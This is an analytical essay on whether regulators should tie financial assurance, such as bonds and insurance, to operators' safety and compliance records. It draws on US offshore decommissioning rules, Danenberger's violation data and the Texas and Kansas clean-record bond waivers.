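# Linking financial assurance to safety records in high-risk industries

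## What financial assurance is for and how a safety record can enter it

Financial assurance is money, or a binding promise of money, that a regulator requires from a business to cover obligations it will or may have later. A company that wants to drill an oil well first posts a bond, so that there is money to plug the well if the company no longer exists when the oil runs out. An oil tanker owner carries insurance against a spill. California required plugging bonds from drillers as early as 1931, and American law now requires some form of assurance from landfills, hazardous-waste plants, offshore platforms, fuel tanks, mines and nuclear power stations.

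Regulators ask for financial assurance because companies may be unable to pay for environmental cleanup when it is due. A company can go bankrupt, in which case environmental claims generally get no priority over those of other creditors, or it can sell its assets piece by piece and dissolve before it has to pay. Boyd (2001), in *Financial Responsibility for Environmental Obligations*, reports that American states had by then spent $70 million plugging some 13,000 orphan wells (unplugged wells with no solvent owner) and had about 57,000 still to plug. His review, written for the research institute Resources for the Future, is openly a defense of the American rules, though he finds many faults in how regulators administer them.

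In most of the programs he describes, the required sum depends on the operation, not on who runs it. For a tanker, it depends on the ship's size, type and cargo. Under a record-based requirement, the sum also depends on the operator's past, which may be its compliance record (the violations, orders and penalties a regulator has recorded against it) or its loss record (the accidents, claims and damage it has caused). Whether this is a good idea depends a great deal on who loses money when something goes wrong, which varies by instrument.

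### The instruments and who bears the loss

A surety bond is a promise by a third party, called the surety, to pay the regulator if the operator defaults. The surety is usually an insurance company, and it may recover the money from the operator afterward, so it bears only the loss that the operator can't cover. The EPA, the US environmental regulator, accepts two kinds of surety bond from hazardous-waste sites. Under a payment bond, the surety pays the cost of closing the site into a standby trust fund, while under a performance bond it may close the site itself instead. A letter of credit works in much the same way through a bank, which may ask for collateral first.

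An insurer pays up to the policy limit whether or not the operator is solvent, and bears that loss itself. Boyd warns regulators to read the contract, because many policies cover only claims that reach the insurer during the policy period. A leak discovered after such a policy lapses is not covered, even if it began years earlier.

With a cash deposit or a trust fund, the operator sets aside its own money and gets back whatever the clean-up does not use. If enough money has been set aside, nobody else pays for the clean-up. EPA's *RCRA Financial Assurance*, a set of training slides on the federal waste law, describes trust funds that operators fill in installments over several years. When the EPA's inspector general sampled hazardous-waste sites, the operators of a significant number had gone out of business or into bankruptcy with the fund only partly full.

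Two further arrangements set no money aside. In self-assurance, a company passes a financial test, showing through its accounts or credit rating that it can pay its own future bills. In a parent guarantee, another company, usually the owner, passes the test and promises to pay on its behalf. EPA's *Financial Assurance Mechanisms for Corporate Owners and Operators* (1998) allowed private owners of municipal landfills to use either one. Both arrangements cost the company almost nothing, but if the company or its parent fails, the public bears the loss.

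Boyd distrusts them, with some reason. Dow Corning had an AA credit rating in 1994 but was bankrupt in 1995, largely because of lawsuits over breast implants, and its bankruptcy left a hazardous-waste site in Michigan without valid assurance. Under the federal rules for such sites, a company that no longer passes the test has until 90 days after the end of its financial year to tell the regulator, and then another 120 days to find a replacement, by which time few sureties or insurers will want its business.

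### A known bill and a possible accident

Regulators use these instruments for two purposes. One is to secure money for a cost that will certainly arise. The main example is decommissioning, which means closing a site safely at the end of its life by plugging wells, removing structures and restoring land. The other is to cover a harm that may never happen, such as an explosion or a spill. Boyd points out that a landfill needs both. Its owner will have to cap, replant and monitor it, and usually posts a bond for that work. The landfill may also contaminate the groundwater or make the neighbors ill, and the owner usually buys insurance for those risks.

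Surety bonds and insurance are priced differently. A surety behind a decommissioning bond expects the operator to do the work and loses money only if the operator is insolvent or no longer exists, so it looks mainly at the risk of bankruptcy and charges a simple percentage of the bond's face value. An insurer expects to pay some claims from solvent clients, so it has much more reason to study how each one runs its business.

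Some of these "known" costs have been underestimated. In an EPA study that Boyd cites, 89 of the landfill closure estimates from 100 facilities were too low, by about $450 million in total. In Pennsylvania in the 1980s, coal companies had posted bonds averaging $730 an acre for land that cost $6,200 an acre to restore, which left the public with most of the risk.

### The judgment-proof problem

Financial assurance is needed because liability law alone gives a company too little reason to avoid harm it could not pay for. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the standard account of why. A party is judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like a liability of $30,000, because either one would take everything they have.

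In the model, x is the cost of care, p(x) is the chance of an accident, which falls as care rises, and h is the harm if one happens. The best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)h. A company with assets y can lose no more than y, so if y is smaller than h, it minimizes x + p(x)y and takes too little care. It stops adding care when another dollar spent would reduce its expected payments by only one dollar, even though that dollar would reduce expected harm by h/y dollars. The company may also enter a business it should stay out of, because it bears only part of the cost of the harm.

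In a hypothetical example, a firm with $20 million in assets faces a 2% yearly chance of an accident that would cost $100 million. A precaution costing $0.5 million a year would cut that chance to 1%. This would reduce the expected harm from $2 million a year to $1 million, so the precaution is worth its cost to society. But the firm can lose only its $20 million, so its own expected loss falls from $0.4 million a year to $0.2 million. Because that saving is less than the precaution's cost, the firm skips it. The firm would need more than $50 million at stake for the precaution to save it more than it costs.

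Those figures assume strict liability, under which the firm pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule it pays only if it was careless, and Shavell shows that this strengthens the incentive to take care, since proper care frees the firm from liability. But the incentive is still too weak in this example, because the firm would be spending $0.5 million to avoid an expected loss of $0.4 million. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) examines a further assumption, that care takes effort rather than money. If the firm spends money on care, it has less left to lose in an accident, which makes care slightly cheaper for it. The effect is trivial here because the firm would have $19.5 million to lose instead of $20 million.

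The obvious remedy is to make the firm buy insurance for the full $100 million, which protects the victims. Its effect on safety depends on the premium, because of moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. The table shows the same precaution under several arrangements. In the two rows with a surety bond, the surety pays the $100 million and then recovers the firm's $20 million.

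| Arrangement | Yearly saving to the firm from the $0.5 million precaution | Does the firm take it? |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance, $20 million in assets | $0.2 million | No |
| Full insurance at a flat premium | Nothing | No |
| Full insurance, premium equal to the expected harm | $1 million | Yes |
| $100 million surety bond at a flat price | $0.2 million | No |
| $100 million surety bond, price equal to the surety's expected loss | $1 million | Yes |
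| $100 million of the firm's own money at stake | $1 million | Yes |

Flat-rate insurance is the worst of these for safety, worse even than no insurance. An uninsured firm would pay $0.1 million for a precaution that saves it $0.2 million, but a firm with full cover at a flat premium would not. Shavell proves more generally that if the law requires full insurance, firms take the right amount of care when insurers can observe care and set premiums accordingly, and no care when insurers cannot. He gives the example of an electric utility worth $200 million that has to buy a $1 billion policy for a nuclear plant. The utility might then drop inspections and training that it would have paid for if its own $200 million were at risk.

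The difficulty remains when someone buys only partial cover. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, describes a less familiar kind of moral hazard that comes from paying the premium. Someone with $200,000 who faces a liability of $1 million and buys $500,000 of cover for $30,000 will still lose everything in an accident, but paying the premium has left them with only $170,000 to protect.

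Requiring the firm to have $100 million of its own would solve the problem of care but could keep out suitable owners. In Shavell's example, a chemical plant could do several million dollars of damage, but an accident is so unlikely that the expected damage is about $100,000. Requiring owners to have $2 million would exclude people who could easily pay the $100,000 and might run the plant tolerably well. He finds that the best insurance requirement is better than the best asset requirement when insurers can observe care, but that either may be better when they cannot.

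How well a premium can reflect safety depends on what the insurer can observe. Shavell notes that an insurer can easily verify a safety device, while the quality of a plant's training is much harder to judge from outside. A record of past violations and accidents can provide indirect evidence of that kind of conduct. The quality of this evidence will vary by industry, but without something like it, the premium will not change with the conduct.

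This also suggests that a safety record matters most when a third party bears the loss or the security falls short of the full cost. An operator that has deposited the whole $100 million in cash will lose its own money if it is careless, and the victims are covered either way, so grading its record would add little. Grading would add more for an operator that pays a flat premium, has a cheap bond or has passed the financial test, because an insurer, a surety or the taxpayer is then relying on its good behavior.

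### Where a record can enter, and what it might predict

A record can affect eligibility for an exemption, the amount required, or the price charged.

Eligibility is the bluntest of these options, since the operator either gets the exemption or does not. The financial test is a natural place to apply this. Boyd quotes the EPA's view that a state may decide that sites with poor compliance histories are not good candidates for the test, and so require a bond or another third-party promise.

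A safety record can change the required amount gradually, though in practice the change often comes in one large step. Federal rules for the injection wells used in oil and gas production let an operator cover many wells with a single "blanket" bond, which is much smaller than the total of separate bonds. To qualify, the operator must have a spotless record of plugging its old wells and meet several other conditions, including having more than five years in the business and passing a financial test. Regulators are in effect accepting the clean record in place of some of the money, since a blanket bond is, as Boyd observes, almost by definition smaller than the obligations it covers.

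The surety or insurer, not the regulator, normally sets the price. A 1994 government study put the price of environmental bonds at roughly 1% to 1.5% of face value a year, and suggested that larger firms with good environmental records could pay less than 1%. At those rates, a regulator who demands another $10 million of bond adds $100,000 to $150,000 to the operator's yearly costs, before any collateral. An insurer can also refuse cover, which can keep an unsafe operator out of the industry where assurance is compulsory. Boyd concludes that a customer's environmental track record will determine the rates and availability of its cover. That fits insurance better than bonds, because by his own account sureties price mainly on bankruptcy risk.

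A bad safety record might predict accidents. It might also predict insolvency, if companies that are short of cash neglect maintenance before they stop paying their bills. Or it might predict whether an operator will clean up when the time comes, which depends partly on willingness as well as money. The EPA distinguished the two when it described the owners of abandoned fuel tanks as "either disinclined or financially unable to comply".

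An operator's risk of accidents can easily differ from its risk of failing to meet its obligations. A driller that has never had a spill may go broke when the oil price falls, and a rich company may have repeated accidents and pay for them all. Dow Corning collapsed because of a medical product, which nobody would have predicted by inspecting the waste site. An insurer covering accidents needs to know how likely they are, but a regulator holding a decommissioning bond needs to know whether the operator will be solvent and willing to do the work in twenty years. If the regulator raises the bond because of a spill, it needs some reason to think that operators with spills are more likely to go bankrupt or abandon their sites.

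The argument for linking security to safety records is that careless operators would pay for more of the risk they create and have a reason to reduce it.

One objection to using safety records is that serious accidents are rare, so a clean record may reflect luck or a short history. Violations may also reveal little about whether a company will run out of money, which its accounts show more directly. Asking for more security from an operator already in trouble could push it into the default that the security is meant to cover. Once money depends on the record, operators have a reason to hide incidents and contest citations, and inspectors may hesitate to issue them. Small companies would carry most of the burden, because large ones can often pass a financial test and post no security. If a regulator required every operator to post security for the full cost, it would protect the public without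 judging anyone's record.

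## United States offshore platforms: the compliance test that was dropped

A company that leases part of the American seabed for oil must plug its wells and remove its platforms within a year after the lease ends, when the lease no longer earns money. Completely removing some of the largest platforms could cost more than $200 million, according to federal estimates in the Los Angeles Times' *Offshore oil rigs could be 'toppled' off California under Trump plan* (2026).

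The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), part of the US Interior Department, decides how much financial assurance a company must post for decommissioning offshore platforms. From 1997 to 2024, one of the criteria was the company's compliance record. BOEM then dropped it because it concluded that violations do not predict which companies will run out of money. If BOEM is right, there is little reason to tie a decommissioning bond to compliance.

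### From five criteria to two

Every offshore leaseholder posts a base bond of a standard amount, and BOEM can demand further security. Under the 1997 rules, it first considered five criteria: the company's financial capacity, its projected financial strength, its stability (five years of continuous operation), its reliability in meeting obligations (judged by credit ratings or trade references), and its record of compliance with laws, regulations and lease terms. The rules did not specify how to weight them.

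The compliance record seems to have counted for little in practice. *Risk Management, Financial Assurance and Loss Prevention* (2020), by BOEM and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which inspects the platforms, describes how BOEM applied the criteria under guidance from 2008. A company that passed certain financial thresholds did not have to post further security. The standard required its potential decommissioning costs to be less than half of its net worth. If one company on a lease qualified, its partners were exempt too, however weak their finances. If two partners qualified, BOEM did not count the cost of that lease against either of them, which made both look financially stronger than they were.

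ATP Oil & Gas was still exempt when it filed for bankruptcy in 2012, as was Bennu Oil & Gas when it filed. Energy XXI and Stone Energy had exemptions less than a year before they filed. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that BOEM held security for less than 8% of an estimated $38.2 billion in decommissioning costs.

BOEM tried to fix the system in September 2016 by issuing guidance that refined the financial criteria. That December, it ordered companies to post security on properties where nobody else was liable. It withdrew the orders two months later so that the first Trump administration could review the policy, and it rescinded the guidance in 2020. In October 2020, the two bureaus proposed replacing all five criteria with two financial tests, but BOEM's part of that proposal never became final. Under the Biden administration,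 BOEM proposed a stricter version in June 2023 and adopted it in April 2024 as *Risk Management and Financial Assurance for OCS Lease and Grant Obligations*. The OCS, or Outer Continental Shelf, is the seabed under federal control.

Under the 2024 rule, a company avoids further security by passing either of two tests. The first is an investment-grade credit rating, at least BBB- from S&P or Baa3 from Moody's. If a company has no rating, BOEM can work out an equivalent from its audited accounts. A company can also use a partner's rating. The second test requires the lease's proved oil and gas reserves to be worth at least three times the cost of decommissioning, so a lease that would cost $40 million to clear needs reserves worth at least $120 million. The theory is that if the company failed, another would buy the lease and take over the obligation.

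A company that fails both tests must post the amount that has a 70% chance of covering the full cost, which BOEM calls the P70 estimate. BOEM expected to collect $6.9 billion in new security this way, so the rules became considerably stricter overall even though it dropped the compliance record.

It has not yet collected the money. Several states and industry associations sued in June 2024, and in April 2025 a federal court in Louisiana paused the case so that the second Trump administration could reconsider the rule. The next month, the Interior Department announced that it would revise the rule, according to Mondaq's *BOEM Proposed Rule Includes Significant Changes To 2024 Financial Assurance Regulations* (2026). The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (2026) proposed a revision in March that would bring back much of the 2020 version.

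| | 2024 rule | March 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest credit rating that avoids further security | BBB- (S&P) or Baa3 (Moody's) | BB- or Ba3 |
| Whose rating counts | The company and its present partners | Also former owners who are still liable |
| Reserves test | At least three times the decommissioning cost | The same |
| Amount required from those who fail | P70 estimate | P50 estimate |
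| Compliance record | Not considered | Not considered |
| BOEM's estimate of the effect | $6.9 billion more security | About $6.2 billion less financial burden |

Security based on a P50 estimate is as likely as not to fall short of the real cost. The Interior Department expects the change to save companies about $484 million a year, according to Offshore's *US Interior Department announces 'rollback' of supplemental financial assurance rule* (2026), and the Independent Petroleum Association of America welcomed it on behalf of smaller producers. No final rule appears to have followed by November 2026. A separate rule planned for 2027 would let companies topple platforms onto the seabed as the default method of decommissioning, which would reduce the cost that both careful and careless operators have to secure.

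BOEM defends the lower credit threshold by citing default rates. On average since 1981, 0.21% of companies rated BBB- have defaulted within a year, compared with 0.87% of those rated BB-, an increase BOEM considers acceptable. In its earlier studies of oil and gas bankruptcies, only two companies rated BB had filed within a year of losing that rating, and both had reorganized without giving up their decommissioning obligations.

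A year is a short horizon for a platform that may stand for another decade. BOEM responds that it reviews every company's finances at least annually and can demand security when they worsen, but it is hard to do this in time. When oil prices collapsed between 2014 and 2016, BOEM did not fully enforce its own guidance because it feared that demanding more bonds would cause more bankruptcies. A warning that came before a company's credit rating fell would let BOEM ask for money while the company still had some. Supporters of the compliance test think violations provide that warning.

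### BOEM's case against the compliance record

When a company breaks the rules offshore, BSEE issues it an incident of noncompliance, or INC. The more serious INCs require the operator to shut down a piece of equipment or the whole facility.

In 2020 the two bureaus reported on their review of BSEE's INC records and its list of properties under increased oversight. They found that the number of INCs a company received depended mainly on how many properties it owned, "irrespective of the company's overall financial health". They also confirmed what companies had told BOEM after the 2016 guidance. Another complaint was that the test was hard to apply fairly, because some violations reveal much less than others about a company's commitment to following the rules.

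In 2023, BOEM went further and claimed that the ratio of violations to components, not just the total number of violations, typically rises with the size and complexity of a company's operations. It also asked the public for evidence on whether violations correlate with default, whether dropping the criterion would weaken the incentive to comply, and whether past violations make a site more expensive to decommission.

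Some commenters wanted to keep the criterion. In the 2024 rule, BOEM replied that they had offered "a conceptual argument" but "no new data" linking a company's compliance to its financial strength. BOEM had examined the number of INCs, their severity and their relationship to companies' financial health, and had found them an unreliable indicator. It added that the program was meant to ensure there would be money to fix problems, not to promote safety, which other regulations cover. BOEM also preferred a forward-looking test to waiting for inspectors to find violations before asking for security.

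The argument about purpose is reasonable, since a surety bond sold at a flat price does little to address the judgment-proof problem. If the bond's only purpose is to pay for decommissioning, a compliance record is useful to the extent that it predicts who will fail to do that work.

BOEM's evidence on that point is thinner than its conclusion suggests. Its explanation of the decision includes no correlations or list of companies. For the business stability criterion, BOEM looked at actual offshore bankruptcies and found no relationship between whether a company had existed for five years and its likelihood of going bankrupt. It describes no similar check of the violations that bankrupt companies had received beforehand. Instead, it compared violations with financial health. If a company cuts maintenance two years before its accounts look bad, its violations will rise while it still appears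 healthy, and a comparison made then will show no relationship even though the violations are an early warning.

The objectors could have done better too. BSEE publishes the INC data, so they did not have to rely on BOEM to analyze it.

A credit rating may already include part of what a compliance record would add. BOEM notes that rating agencies consider a company's history and senior management as well as its accounts. An inspection record would be more likely to add information when a company has no rating, because BOEM then uses a credit model to calculate a substitute from audited financial statements. These unrated companies could matter a good deal, since BOEM says that large companies often pass aging properties to smaller and less experienced ones, including private equity firms.

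### Counts and rates

Elmer Danenberger (2026), a former offshore safety regulator, disagrees with BOEM on almost every point. In comments on the March proposal, he asks the government to make compliance and safety a primary consideration in deciding who posts more security. He argues that BOEM was wrong to infer that violations depend only on the number and complexity of a company's facilities, because decades of data adjusted for activity show marked differences between operators. By his figures, the best companies in 2022, both large and small, had 50% to 90% fewer INCs per facility inspection than the Gulf of Mexico average.

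Two invented operators show why the adjustment matters. Alder is a large company with 200 platforms, and Birch is a small one with ten. Inspectors visit each platform twice a year.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms | 200 | 10 |
| Inspections in the year | 400 | 20 |
| INCs in the year | 200 | 30 |
| INCs per inspection | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Alder has far more violations in total, but inspectors find three times as many per visit on Birch's platforms. If BOEM based security on the total, it would demand more from Alder, the better-run company, for as long as Alder remained large. BOEM is right to reject such a rule, but its objection does not apply to a rule based on violations per visit, which would identify Birch as the worse operator.

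BOEM's 2023 claim that violations per component also rise with size is a more serious difficulty. If the claim is right, a simple rate might be unfair to large companies, and the regulator would have to compare Alder with other companies running platforms of similar size and complexity. That comparison could still be worthwhile, because even if size explains most of the difference between companies' violations, the rest may predict which companies will fail. Danenberger's figures suggest that size leaves a lot unexplained, since some of his best performers are large.

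Rates, though, are unreliable for small companies. Suppose a third operator is exactly as careful as Alder but receives only ten inspections a year. It should expect five INCs. If violations arrive at random, it will get eight or more in about 13% of years, and its rate will then be at least 60% higher than Alder's by chance. Averaging over several years would help, but the record would then respond more slowly to a real decline in safety. Inspectors may also return more often to operators they distrust, which would change the number of both inspections and violations.

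Weighting violations by severity would partly address the complaint that some are more serious than others. BSEE already distinguishes violations that require a shutdown, and Danenberger reports both figures for some of his examples.

### The companies that failed

His main evidence is a group of companies that had poor records before they failed. He gives the following figures.

| Operator | Period | INCs | INCs requiring a shutdown | What happened next |
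|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Elk | 2010–2012 | 415 | 218 | Explosion killed three workers in November 2012, followed by criminal charges and bankruptcy |
| Fieldwood | 2016–2017 | 818 | 401 | Bankruptcy in 2018 |
| Energy XXI | 2016–2017 | 465 | 240 | Merger with Cox in 2018 |
| Cox | 2022 | No total given | No total given | Bankruptcy in 2023 |

Over its short history, Black Elk received 1,107 INCs, of which 464 required a shutdown. Danenberger reports that Cox was among the leaders in violations in 2022 and was responsible for nine of the 30 incidents that year serious enough for BSEE to investigate. He gives no count for Signal Hill, which ran two platforms in the Santa Barbara Channel off California, but says violations data and inspectors' feedback made its financial failure predictable.

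Danenberger offers several reasons why bad safety and financial failure should go together. Companies that operate unsafely tend to make less money. Accidents reflect management and culture, and a company that neglects safety rules is unlikely to make decommissioning a priority. An accident can also ruin a company, as may have happened with Black Elk. These explanations are plausible, and the timing fits at least two of the failures well. Fieldwood's and Cox's violations came shortly before their bankruptcies, when a regulator could have used them. Energy XXI is a weaker example because Danenberger uses its record to question the merger, not to predict a later failure of its own.

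However, the figures are raw counts. Danenberger's answer to BOEM depends on rates, but he does not give the rates for the companies that failed. Fieldwood had by far the most violations in the Gulf in 2016 and 2017, but that would be expected if it had the most platforms. Cox's nine incidents out of 30 would be alarming for a company with 5% of the Gulf's platforms and unremarkable for one with 30%. As for severity, around half of the INCs at Fieldwood, at Energy XXI and at Black Elk in 2010–2012 required a shutdown, but this means little without the share for companies that stayed in business.

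He also chose these companies after they had failed, so their bad records don't by themselves show that a bad record predicts bankruptcy. That depends on how many surviving operators also had bad records. Suppose ten of 100 operators go bankrupt over a decade, and eight of those ten had bad records. If 20 of the 90 survivors also had bad records, then eight of the 28 operators with bad records failed (29%), compared with two of the other 72 (3%), and a bad record was a very useful warning. But if 72 of the survivors had bad records, the failure rate was 10% in both groups (eight of 80 and two of 20), and the record predicted nothing.

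Even in the favorable case, 20 of the 28 operators with bad records survive, and requiring all 28 to post more security would be expensive for them. BOEM estimated that its 2024 rule would cost companies more than $550 million a year in extra premiums for the $6.9 billion of new security. That is about 8% of the amount secured, several times the going rate for environmental bonds in 1994. At 8%, another $20 million of security would cost an operator $1.6 million a year.

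The age of the platforms may also explain both the violations and the bankruptcies. Fieldwood, Cox and Black Elk grew quickly by taking over leases from other companies. Old platforms probably have more violations because their equipment is worn, and they have less oil left to pay for decommissioning. If so, violations might still help to predict failure, but the regulator could look directly at platform age and remaining reserves. Oil prices also matter. BOEM and BSEE attribute the distress of several bankrupt companies to the fall in prices at the end of 2014, which had nothing to do with how well anyone ran a platform.

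Signal Hill failed partly because the government did not adequately control the security the company had already provided. It let the company draw on its decommissioning account to pay for operations, despite objections from government staff. According to Danenberger, relying on estimates of the remaining reserves also failed completely at this field. Better inspection data might have alerted officials sooner, but locking the account would have protected the money whatever the company's record.

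To test whether violations predict insolvency, researchers would have to start with every operator at a given date, including those that never failed. They would calculate each operator's violations per inspection or per component over the previous few years, adjust for the size, age and type of its facilities, and then track which operators went bankrupt or left platforms behind. Ideally, they would record those two outcomes separately, because a bankrupt company's assets may go to a buyer who decommissions the platforms, and a solvent company may delay decommissioning for years.

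The researchers should then check whether the record predicts failures better than the credit rating and the reserves test, because BOEM already has those. They should fit the model to one period, test it on later failures, and report how many healthy companies it would have flagged and how long before each bankruptcy the warning came. If violations jump only in the last few months before bankruptcy, the company will already be unable to buy a bond.

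There may be too few bankruptcies to determine precisely whether a company with an unusually high violation rate is more likely to default than its credit rating suggests. Offshore leaseholders have filed for bankruptcy just over 30 times since 2009, and some of the roughly 390 companies with an interest in offshore leases or related rights are investors that operate nothing and so have no inspection record of their own. But even a rough result would be better than what either side has offered. BOEM has shown that the total number of violations is a poor measure, and Danenberger has shown that some companies with many violations failed, but neither has answered this question.

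Danenberger suspects that BOEM misunderstood the link between safety and finance because it handled the money while BSEE handled the inspections. In July, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reported the decision to combine the two bureaus, which now form the Marine Minerals Administration. The merger should make it easier to compare inspection records with financial ones, though Democrats and environmentalists object that it undoes reforms made after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster.

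### Whether former owners already protect the public

The industry also has reason to resist higher security because someone else can often be made to pay. Under predecessor liability, the government can make former owners of a lease pay for decommissioning if the present owner fails. A former owner is liable for wells and platforms that existed when it sold its share, and the government can require any liable company to do the whole job. Anything built later is the responsibility of the company that built it, its partners and subsequent owners.

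Producers complained that the 2024 rule would tie up their capital even where a financially strong company had previously owned the lease. BOEM now agrees. It argues that security in such cases mainly protects the former owner, which can protect itself, and reports that sellers have started to require surety bonds or trust accounts from buyers. It believes the market can manage and price this risk without the government.

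History gives this argument some support. By 2020, offshore bankruptcies had involved about $7.5 billion in decommissioning costs, but BOEM and BSEE considered the public's exposure much smaller because partners and former owners remained liable and other companies bought many of the assets. For decades the government paid for no offshore decommissioning, but Danenberger says it is now paying for such work in the Matagorda Island area of the Gulf.

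BOEM acknowledges that although there have been fewer bankruptcies since 2019, losses have recently increased because some properties have no former owner who can be held responsible. Under the proposal, it could still demand security in those cases. In 2024, BOEM also warned against taking comfort from low past losses, since companies had so far decommissioned relatively few of the major facilities.

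The law is less settled than the industry suggests. Danenberger points out that the rule on former owners dates only from 1997, when much of the offshore infrastructure was already in place. In 1988, the head of the agency then in charge wrote that companies that sold their leases would not be responsible if the buyers failed. It is unclear whether companies that sold before 1997 are liable, whom the government should pursue first, and how responsible a company should be for neglect by a buyer several sales later. Danenberger wants the government to settle these questions before it relaxes the security requirements.

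Predecessor liability also does little to make the present owner careful. If a rich former owner will pay for the decommissioning, the present owner has less reason to save for it. BOEM argued in 2023 that ignoring former owners' financial strength would discourage companies from neglecting these costs. A seller can examine the buyer's safety record and ask for a larger bond if it is poor, which would amount to a private record-based requirement. But it can do this only at the time of the sale, so a company that sold a lease in 2000 has no such control when the buyer sells to someone worse in 2015. Danenberger suggests that the government should not approve the later sale until the former owner it holds responsible has approved a funding agreement with the new owner.

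A compliance record would be most useful on leases where no solvent former owner is clearly liable. The public bears the loss on those leases if the operator fails, so even a modest improvement in predicting failure could be worth having. A regulator that wanted to try a record-based requirement offshore could begin there. On other leases, grading the present operator would mostly save the former owner money.

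### Barring operators instead of charging them more

Several objectors to the 2024 rule wanted BOEM to restrict what a company could do based on its record. BOEM lists proposals to refuse exemptions to any company with disused equipment still standing offshore, to refuse new leases to owners of abandoned or idle wells, and to grade companies on safety and environmental measures (regulators in Alberta and Queensland score operators in related ways). BOEM adopted none of them. Danenberger proposes instead that companies should have to show that they can operate safely and comply with the rules before they may acquire more properties. He blames both lax approval of lease transfers and weak financial assurance for the rapid growth of Fieldwood, Cox and Black Elk.

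Blocking a purchase takes no cash from a company that may already be short of it, so it is less likely than demanding a larger bond to cause the failure that the regulator fears. It also leaves the platform with its present owner, who is often the stronger of the two companies. Blocking the purchase makes sense even if the company's safety record predicts accidents better than it predicts insolvency, because a regulator can reasonably keep a dangerous operator from acquiring more platforms whatever its finances.

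Mistakes would do more harm under a ban, though. A sound company that BOEM wrongly asks for $20 million in security pays a premium and keeps operating, while one that it wrongly bars from buying leases may be unable to replace its declining wells. A ban would therefore need stronger evidence than a surcharge, but both rely on the same inspection data. A ban could also leave aging fields with large companies that no longer want them and may close them early. Early closure would reduce oil production somewhat, but the decommissioning would fall to a company that can afford it.

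New companies would be difficult to judge in either case. Black Elk was new in 2007 and had no record to examine. By the 2012 explosion it had hundreds of violations, which might have justified refusing it more platforms. To remove the platforms Black Elk already owned, the government would still have needed enough money from the company or from a solvent former owner.

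## Texas and Kansas oil wells: clean records in place of bonds

Offshore, the compliance record was one of five criteria and seems to have changed few decisions. Texas relied on it far more for its oil and gas wells. From 1991, an operator with a clean record could pay the state $100 a year instead of posting a bond. Most operators did so until the legislature ended the option in the early 2000s. Kansas still had a similar option in its 2020 statutes.

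A waiver like this is the strongest form of record-based requirement because a clean record replaces the bond entirely. If the regulator misjudges the operator, it has no bond to draw on.

### The $100 option in Texas

Texas has had a fund for plugging abandoned wells since 1965, and by the 1980s most of its income came from drilling permits. When oil prices collapsed in the mid-1980s, companies drilled less, so the fund's income fell just as many operators went out of business and left their wells unplugged. The Railroad Commission of Texas, which regulates the state's oil and gas industry, asked for more money and power. In 1991 the legislature passed Senate Bill 1103, which set up a larger Oil Field Cleanup Fund and required financial assurance from the state's roughly 12,500 operators. The commission's *Well Plugging Primer* (2000) lists the ways they could comply.

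| Option | What the operator provided |
|---|---|
| Individual bond or letter of credit | $2 for each foot of depth, added up over all its wells |
| Blanket bond or letter of credit | $25,000 for up to 10 wells, $50,000 for 11 to 99, $250,000 for 100 or more |
| Clean record | $100 a year |
| Percentage fee | 3% a year of the bond it would otherwise have needed |
| Lien | First claim on equipment with a salvage value equal to the bond |

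To use the $100 option, an operator needed an acceptable record of complying with safety and pollution rules over the previous 48 months. It also had to have no outstanding violations, no unpaid penalties and no debt to the state for past clean-ups. These last three conditions also applied to its officers, directors and general partners, and to anyone who owned more than 25% of it. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 2131*, a 2001 proposal to abolish the option, quotes these terms from the law then in force.

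Texans called this the "good guy" option. Operators chose it in 76% of license renewals between 1992 and 2001, according to Judson Boomhower's *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (2015).

From fiscal year 1992 through 1999, Texas plugged 11,091 abandoned wells for about $50 million, or $6.2 million a year. If three-quarters of the 12,500 operators paid the $100 fee, it raised a little under $1 million a year. The fund's other income came from drilling permits, penalties, a small charge on every barrel of oil and other industry payments, so operators who plugged their own wells also paid for those who didn't. The waiver's share of the $50 million is unknown, because the total probably includes the cost of plugging many wells that operators abandoned before 1991, as well as wells whose operators never qualified for the $100 fee, and the commission's figures do not separate them.

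More plugging costs were still to come. In August 1999, another 25,700 wells had been idle for over a year without the commission's permission. Plugging them all, at an average of $4,500 a well, would have cost more than $115 million, though some of their operators could presumably still pay.

### Who gained most from the waiver

The $100 option was worth the most to companies that sureties considered riskiest. Boomhower gives a typical surety bond price of 1% to 2.5% of face value a year, but the price could exceed 10% to 15% for a company with weak finances or a poor safety record.

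Suppose two operators have ten wells each and equally clean records, but one has savings and the other has none. Without the waiver, each would need a $25,000 blanket bond. If a surety charged the first operator 2% a year and the second 15%, their annual premiums would be $500 and $3,750. Paying the state $100 a year instead would save the first operator $400 and the second $3,650. The state would then be taking on the operator that a surety considered riskier for $100 a year, even if both records were perfectly accurate.

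The waiver was also a weak reward for good behavior. An operator that lost its clean record could pay the 3% fee instead of getting a bond from a surety. On a $25,000 bond, the fee was $750 a year, only $650 more than operators with clean records paid. The difference was larger for an operator with 100 or more wells, which would have owed $7,500.

Senate Bill 1103 had a harsher penalty for violations. It barred the commission from accepting a drilling application if the company, or another under the same ownership, had unresolved violations from the past five years. This mattered much more to companies that wanted to drill than to those that relied on old wells.

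### The Kansas test

The Kansas Legislature's *Licensure of operators and contractors; requirements; notification of surface owner* (2020) lets an operator pay the same $100 instead of posting a bond if it has an acceptable record on safety and pollution over the preceding 36 months. The operator must also have no unpaid fines, penalties or costs, and no outstanding orders except those it is disputing. Its officers and directors must not have a substantial association with another operator that has such orders or debts.

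Operators who fail the test can buy a bond, offer a lien on equipment or pay a yearly fee of 6% of the blanket bond. For 25 wells deeper than 2,000 feet, the blanket bond is $30,000, so the fee is $1,800. An operator with good finances would pay less by buying the bond, which would cost $600 a year at a rate of 2%. Losing a clean record would therefore cost that operator $500 a year, and it would cost a company that no surety would cover $1,700 a year.

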